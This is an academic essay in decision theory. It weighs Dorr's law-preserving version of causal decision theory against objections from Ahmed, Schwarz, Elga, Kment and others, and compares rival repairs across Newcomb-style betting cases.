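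CDT's agreement with EDT about bets on the past also depends on determinism. In Ahmed's chancy variant, where a claim about the distant past only probably matches Alice's choice, the laws do not entail what she will do. We can vary her act while holding both the laws and the exact past fixed, so Dorr's argument gives no reason to let the past vary. CDT then still recommends raising her hand, even if the laws make a match 99.99 per cent likely. It is odd that so small a departure from determinism reverses the advice, and a defender of the package has to accept this or find another reason to let the past vary.

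### Is the theory motivated?

Ahmed wanted his cases to support EDT, so he also had to rule out causal theories that avoid the bad advice. According to Dorr, Ahmed calls one such theory, CDT combined with Barry Loewer's account of counterfactuals, "unmotivated" and "arbitrary" in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Loewer's account draws on statistical mechanics, and Gallow classes it among the views that hold fixed only the macroscopic features of the distant past. Dorr assumes that Ahmed would extend the complaint to any view that preserves the laws.

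The complaint rests on Ahmed's view that people accept CDT because they think you should choose the option you expect to cause the best results, and ignore what it reveals about matters you can't influence. If Alice's bet doesn't cause P to be true or false, then a theory that lets P vary with her bet conflicts with this idea. Ahmed sees no other reason to prefer such a theory to EDT.

Dorr replies that counterfactual reasoning is appealing in its own right. It gives what he regards as the right answers in Newcomb's problem and in "medical" versions of it, where an act is a symptom of a disease, or of the disease's cause, but does not itself cause the disease. It also fits the way people defend those answers. Someone who takes both boxes naturally explains that, whatever is in the opaque box, she would get $1,000 more by taking both than by taking one. She may also mention causation if pressed,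 but philosophers have found it hard to say exactly how causation and counterfactuals are related. Dorr therefore sees nothing arbitrary in a theory that relies on counterfactuals and allows that they occasionally diverge from causation.

Dorr also doubts that Ahmed's causal idea, taken literally, could guide anyone in a deterministic world. Lewis did not think our acts cause the small miracles that would have preceded them. On his view, we seem to have no more causal influence over the laws than over the distant past. But a theory that held both fixed could not compare two different acts. Ahmed avoids this problem by holding fixed only particular facts that the agent can't influence, not generalisations such as laws. Dorr accepts that this is one way to make the idea precise, but sees no obvious reason to think it is the only way or the best one.

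Ahmed also calls the combination of causal decision theory and Loewer's account "unstable". Dorr suggests that Ahmed at one point assumes that everyday counterfactuals hold the past fixed, in which case the theory would need a special conditional for decisions. Dorr agrees that this would be a problem, because it would be mysterious if ordinary language couldn't express something so important to us. But he thinks everyday counterfactuals already hold the laws fixed.

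Dorr's reply shows that the theory has a motivation, but Newcomb's problem can't show that the motivation is counterfactual rather than causal. The contents of the opaque box are both causally and counterfactually independent of your choice, so a two-boxer could be relying on either kind of independence. Only cases with one kind but not the other can settle the matter, such as Betting on the Laws and Betting on the Past. Most people share Dorr's judgment about Betting on the Laws, but Schwarz has the opposite intuition about Betting on the Past.

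Schwarz considers the version without a bookmaker, in which Alice wants P to be true and also likes raising her hand. On Dorr's view she should lower it, because P would then be true. But lowering her hand would not make P true, and we could not praise her for bringing it about. Nothing good would result from the act, and she mildly dislikes the act itself, so Schwarz asks why we should think it is any good. To him, P looks like a prediction that she will lower her hand. It would be good news if someone had made that prediction, but she has no control over whether anyone did. Schwarz would still choose Dorr's theory over EDT. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* (2024), quotes Adam Elga making a similar point, that anyone sympathetic to the causal argument for taking two boxes is under some pressure to take Bet 1. McNamara himself thinks Bet 2 is the right choice.

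### Is the theory causal?

In his 2010 draft, *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed also notes that CDT would not recommend Bet 1 if it used backtracking counterfactuals, but that it would then not deserve to be called causal. Dorr regards this as a question of terminology. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), Brian Hedden of the Australian National University accepts the distinction and argues that we should replace causal decision theory, properly so called, with a better, counterfactual theory. He argues that the two theories differ in cases of overdetermination, constitution and determinism.

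Gallow gives an example of each. In the first, you want a window broken, and someone else's rock is about to break it. If you throw your own rock, it will knock the other one aside and break the window instead. Your throw would cause the result you want, but the window will break anyway, so you have no reason to throw. In the second, you want to go for a walk for its own sake. The walk would give you what you want without causing it, since nothing causes itself. Hedden concludes that a truly causal theory would favour the pointless throw and ignore the value of the walk.

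Gallow replies that the founders of CDT never held such a theory. Stalnaker, Gibbard, Harper, Lewis, Sobel and Joyce all used counterfactuals, and Brian Skyrms, who preferred to avoid them, accepted a counterfactual version of his theory. In Gallow's view, the "causal" in the name refers to influence, and CDT is concerned only with that. Your throw would cause the window to break, but it would not influence whether it breaks. The walk is no problem for CDT either, because CDT assigns values to whole outcomes, which include the act itself. In Gallow's example, you value both a walk and having cake at dinner, and dinner is already prepared. Lewis's formula gives the walk a score of 3 and staying at home a score of 1.

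The third case is a bet with Ahmed's payoffs, except that P concerns the laws whatever they may be rather than a named system L. Hedden argues that CDT prefers Bet 1, because we control neither the laws nor the initial state of the universe, and Bet 1 pays more whether P is true or false. Gallow answers that on this reading Alice can't possibly take Bet 1 while P is true, so there is no $10 win for CDT to count. If we hold the laws fixed, every version of CDT recommends Bet 2. If we accept small miracles, the advice depends on what Alice expects to do. Let p be her credence that she will take Bet 2. If she is in fact going to take Bet 1, then taking Bet 2 would have required a small miracle. The laws would not then have settled her choice, so P would have been false and she would have lost $10. The scores are therefore:

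Bet 1: −1

Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 2 is better when p exceeds 9/11. This is the same threshold as before, but p is now her confidence about her own act rather than about L. Gallow stresses that Hedden's theory and Lewis's give the same advice once we agree on how to read the counterfactuals.

If Gallow is right, changing the theory's name does not answer Schwarz. The window case shows that causing a good result is not enough to make an act worth doing. The walk is worth taking even though it causes nothing good, but only because it is good in itself. Neither example involves an act whose whole value comes from something that depends on the act but is not its effect, which is how Dorr describes Bet 2.

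Loewer avoids the problem by accepting that our decisions give us some control over the microscopic past. On his view, Alice can make P true, so her choice of Bet 2 brings about something good. But this is close to the backward influence that Ahmed found incredible. Dorr denies that the past's dependence on our decisions is causation, so he has to say that Alice has a reason to take Bet 2 simply because P would be true if she took it.

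## Which objections does the view face, and do other repairs do better?

Whether that is reason enough depends partly on whether Bet 2 is the right choice. If Schwarz is right that P is like a prediction already made, CDT needed no repair in this case, and Dorr's version recommends the wrong bet.

### Is Bet 1 a mistake?

A committed two-boxer takes both boxes even when the predictor is infallible, so Ahmed's point that Alice is sure to lose a dollar on Bet 1 will not by itself persuade them. Kment adds that for Alice, raising her hand is like betting that she is not making that very bet.

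Sandgren and Williamson try to explain what is wrong with such a choice through the case of Simone, who is convinced of determinism. She can bet on a claim about the past that she thinks 99 per cent likely, winning a car worth $10,000 if it is true and losing $10 if it is false. But she knows that the claim, together with the laws, entails that she will not bet. If she ignores this and treats the past as settled, the bet looks worth about $9,900. Yet she can win only by breaking a law of nature. Sandgren and Williamson accept that she would win the car if she bet, but call it wishful to bet for that reason.

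Schwarz defends the opposite view only tentatively. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, he says that he has no strong intuitions about Betting on the Past and that Betting on the Laws is the real challenge to CDT. He is even tempted to say that there is no fact about what Alice should do in either case, because the supposition that she acts in a given way may be undefined for the propositions involved. Because the verdict is so uncertain, Betting on the Past is weak evidence either way about Dorr's theory.

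### An agent who knows about the past

A more serious objection reverses the roles of the past and the laws. In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz imagines an agent with strong independent evidence for P, perhaps because God has told her that it is true. She lowers her hand to affirm P or raises it to deny P, and she cares only about speaking truly.

On Dorr's view, if L is true she would speak truly whatever she did. If she lowered her hand, P would be true, and if she raised it, P would be false. Schwarz concludes that she should deny P, because in some other deterministic worlds P is false whatever she does. But there may also be worlds where P is true whatever she does, and her evidence favours those. Suppose that she is 90 per cent confident of L, and 90 per cent confident of P whether or not L is true. If P does not depend on her act when L is false, the scores are:

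Affirm P: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

Deny P: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91

So Dorr's theory gives the right advice here. EDT gives the same scores as Dorr's theory if her choice is no evidence about L, and no evidence about P when L is false. An agent certain of L would be indifferent between the options on both theories.

The result changes if the proposition picks out only one past, rather than every past that leads by L to the same act. Williamson and Sandgren describe a scientist who is 99 per cent confident of S, the claim that the universe was once in a particular exact state. She is convinced of determinism but need not know which laws are true. On Dorr's view, if S is true, it would have been false had she acted differently.

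| | If she affirmed S | If she denied S |
|---|---|---|
| S is true and she will affirm it | speaks truly | speaks truly |
| S is true and she will deny it | speaks falsely | speaks falsely |
| S is false and would be false either way | speaks falsely | speaks truly |

This is the table for Betting on the Laws with S in place of L. Denying S scores 0.01 more than affirming it, so CDT on Dorr's view recommends denying a claim she is almost certain is true. If her choice gives her no evidence about S, affirming scores 0.99 on EDT and denying scores 0.01. But EDT avoids the problem only while she is unsure of the laws. If she knew them, and S together with them entailed that she would affirm S, then denying S would be conclusive evidence that S was false, and EDT would recommend denial too.

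Gallow gives a version with money. You are certain of determinism and of the initial conditions. The first bet pays $10 if you are right about the initial conditions and nothing otherwise. The second pays $1 if you are right and $11 otherwise. Let p be your credence that you will take the first bet. On Dorr's view, the first bet is worth 10p dollars and the second is worth 11p + (1 − p), or 10p + 1. CDT therefore recommends the second bet, even though you are certain that it will pay $1 if you take it and that the first will pay $10 if you take it.

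Dorr could reply, as with Lavinia, that no human could formulate such a belief, and that our intuitions about these agents are therefore less trustworthy than our intuitions about people who believe in simple laws. If S were simple, he could hold it fixed instead. That doesn't help if the laws and the complete initial state are both simple, since he can't hold both fixed and still let the agent's act vary. Williamson and Sandgren answer that a correct decision theory never recommends anything irrational, and that causal theorists already rely on far-fetched cases such as Newcomb's problem. I think the complexity reply only weakens the objection, since an agent could trust a reliable informant about a state she could not describe herself.

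Kment's counterexample works even if the agent knows nothing about the exact past. It keeps the payoffs of Betting on the Past but changes the proposition to the claim that the laws, whatever they are, and the state the universe was actually in at noon yesterday together entail that she does not raise her hand. An agent certain of determinism knows that this is true if and only if she keeps her hand down, so raising it is again a sure loss of $1. On Dorr's view, the laws would have been the same whatever she did, and "actually" picks out the same state of the universe either way. The proposition therefore does not depend on her act, and CDT rates raising her hand $9 higher. A defender of Dorr can borrow Schwarz's complaint that people don't naturally hear "actually" in this rigid way. But Dorr's theory then avoids the sure loss in Ahmed's case and still leads to it in one that looks very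 similar.

### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proved that no "suppositional" theory can recommend affirming L and also recommend taking two boxes in every case with the structure of Newcomb's problem. On a suppositional theory, the value of an act is its expected value on the supposition that you perform it, calculated with probabilities that depend on your credences and the act but not on the prizes. EDT and most versions of CDT, including Dorr's, are suppositional.

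Elga uses two cases. Your credences are the same in both, and you think L is more likely true than false. The first case is Betting on the Laws, where you raise your hand to affirm L and keep it down to deny L. The second case involves R, the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with L, entails that you raise your hand. The truth of R is worth a large amount M to you, and keeping your hand down is worth a small amount T.

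| | R is true | R is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | M | 0 |
| Keep it down | M + T | T |

If M is a million and T is a thousand, these are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. You can't influence what happened in 1900, and keeping your hand down is better by T whether or not R is true. A two-boxer therefore seems committed to keeping it down, whatever the sizes of M and T.

Write Pr↑ for your probabilities on the supposition that you raise your hand, and Pr↓ for those on the supposition that you keep it down. If L is true and you raise your hand, R must be true. If L is true and you keep it down, R must be false. So R is at least as probable as L on the first supposition, and at most as probable as not-L on the second. A theory that tells you to affirm L must also make Pr↑(L) greater than Pr↓(not-L). Together these give:

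Pr↑(R) ≥ Pr↑(L) > Pr↓(not-L) ≥ Pr↓(R)

R is therefore more probable on the supposition that you raise your hand. If M is large enough compared with T, you should raise it according to the theory, which is equivalent to taking one box.

Dorr's theory drops the demand that you take two boxes in every such case. Under the theory, raising your hand is worth at least $990,000 and keeping it down at most $11,000, given a credence of 0.99 in L and the Newcomb payoffs. Elga suggests that a causal theorist who follows Dorr could tolerate this because the agent's values are so eccentric, much as Dorr tolerates the consequences for Lavinia's career. Elga finds both demands appealing and does not choose between them.

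### Can deliberation escape the proof?

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco replies that your credences need not be the same in both cases by the time you act. Learning what the prizes are can change what you expect to do, which can in turn change what you think L predicts.

Fusco would permit any act that looks at least as good as the alternatives as you become certain of performing it. Suppose that a reliable predictor has left you $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that you would stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that you would go there. If you are 75 per cent confident that you will stay, the expected value of staying is $7.50 and that of going is $3.75. But as you set off for Secaucus, you become more confident that she predicted you would go, and once your confidence in going passes 40 per cent, going has the higher expected value. Whichever option you choose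 will look better by the time you have chosen it, so Fusco would permit either.

On this approach, you could become confident that you will raise your hand in Elga's first case and that you will keep it down in the second. Elga's proof shows that no single set of credences supports both choices at the moment of decision. Fusco points out that the proof doesn't rule out starting from the same credences in both cases and reaching both choices.

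This works for the New Jersey example, but it does not explain why you should affirm L. Let r be your credence in R at any stage of deliberation, and hold it fixed across your options, as a two-boxer would. If you raised your hand, L could be true only if R was true, so affirming L scores at most r. If you kept it down, L would be false whenever R was true, so denying L scores at least r. Affirming L therefore never scores higher than denying it, however r changes. Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different had you acted otherwise, on the ground that the advice in cases like the New Jersey one does not depend on it. The advice in Betting on the Laws does depend on it, because the payoff depends on whether L would have been true.

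### Other repairs

Sandgren and Williamson keep Lewis's counterfactuals but ignore some of them. Their Selective CDT first removes any combination of act and state that you are certain would break the laws. It then adjusts your credences in the remaining states separately for each act and calculates expected value as usual. In Betting on the Past, only the $1 loss remains for Bet 1 and only the $1 win for Bet 2, so the theory recommends Bet 2. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, no combination is removed, and the theory recommends taking both boxes. Their article does not discuss Dorr.

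The adjustment may weaken the case for two-boxing. Elga credits Toby Solomon with defending the requirement that, when you compare your options, you give the same probability to anything you can't influence, including the past and the laws. Two-boxers apply this requirement to the million. But selective CDT gives P a probability of 0 when evaluating Bet 1 and 1 when evaluating Bet 2, although Alice can't influence P. Sandgren and Williamson answer that they exclude outcomes because pursuing them is futile, not because of what an act would reveal.

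Williamson and Sandgren's other proposal adds impossible worlds to Lewis's account. In the nearest world where you act otherwise, the past and the laws are exactly as in ours, even though together they entail that you don't act otherwise. The proposal confines the contradiction as far as possible to the moment of choice. L and S stay fixed, so you should affirm each of them when you believe it. P stays fixed too, which by itself favours Bet 1, but Williamson and Sandgren intend the proposal to work alongside Selective CDT. They argue that Dorr's account may suit ordinary speech but can't guide decisions, because of its advice about S. Their own account must treat some contradictory worlds as more similar to ours than any consistent world where you act differently.

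Gallow also holds both the past and the laws fixed, but without impossible worlds. He evaluates a counterfactual using a model of which variables influence which, changing the act and keeping everything the act does not influence. In one model, the laws would still have held if you had acted otherwise, and in another, the past would have been the same. We can't combine these results to derive a contradiction, because the past and the laws together determine the act, and so no correct model can include all three. The theory gives the right advice about L and about initial conditions, and it implies that Alice should take Bet 1. That is an advantage for anyone who shares Schwarz's intuitions about both of Ahmed's cases. But the theory has no answer when a bet concerns the past and the laws jointly, and Gallow is unsure what you should do then.

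Kment combines EDT and CDT. On his theory, you should assess your options by EDT on the assumption that facts beyond your influence determine what you do, and by CDT on the assumption that they do not. You then average the two assessments, weighting each by how likely you think its assumption is. This theory recommends Bet 2. Someone certain of determinism should also follow EDT in Newcomb's problem and take one box, whereas Dorr's theory recommends both boxes to determinists and indeterminists alike.

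On McNamara's view, what we hold fixed depends on the context. Each decision raises a question about the background facts, and we hold its answer fixed in the relevant counterfactuals. The possible answers must be causally independent of your choice and compatible with each option. In Betting on the Laws the question is whether L is true, and in Newcomb's problem it is what the opaque box contains. Betting on the Past raises two competing questions, whether P is true and whether L is true, and Alice can't hold both answers fixed while varying her act. McNamara proposes holding fixed only what the two questions have in common. Here they have nothing in common, so his theory agrees with EDT and recommends Bet 2. He thinks the example of Frank shows that we sometimes hold the laws fixed, but not that we always do.

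For an agent certain of L, or nearly so, the verdicts are as follows.

| | Betting on the Laws | Betting on the Past | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-preserving CDT | affirm L | Bet 2 | both boxes |
| Selective CDT | needs a supplement | Bet 2, if certain of L | both boxes |
| Impossible worlds alone | affirm L | Bet 1 | both boxes |
| Gallow's semantics | affirm L | Bet 1 | both boxes |
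| Kment's theory | affirm L, in some versions | Bet 2 | one box, if certain of determinism |
| Contextualist CDT | affirm L | Bet 2 | both boxes |

Selective CDT combined with impossible worlds matches Dorr's verdicts on all three problems and also gives the right advice about S. But its recommendation is less clear for someone who is only 99 per cent confident that the $10 win would break the laws. If excluding an outcome requires certainty, the combination implies that she should go back to Bet 1. Sandgren and Williamson consider a lower threshold, or a rule based on what she knows, but don't choose between them. Dorr's theory needs no such rule, because her credence in L enters the calculation directly.

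McNamara's theory also matches Dorr's verdicts, and he says it handles the cases that Williamson and Sandgren, Gallow, and Kment raise against Dorr. Its weak point is the choice of question. Elga had suggested a similar approach, but warned that it is hard to say in general which facts an agent should hold fixed, especially when one decision combines a bet on the laws with a bet on the past. McNamara's restrictions help with this. In Newcomb's problem, for example, they rule out asking whether the predictor was right, because the answer depends on what you choose. But they don't explain why Alice should give equal weight to a question about L when her payoffs depend only on P and on which bet she takes.
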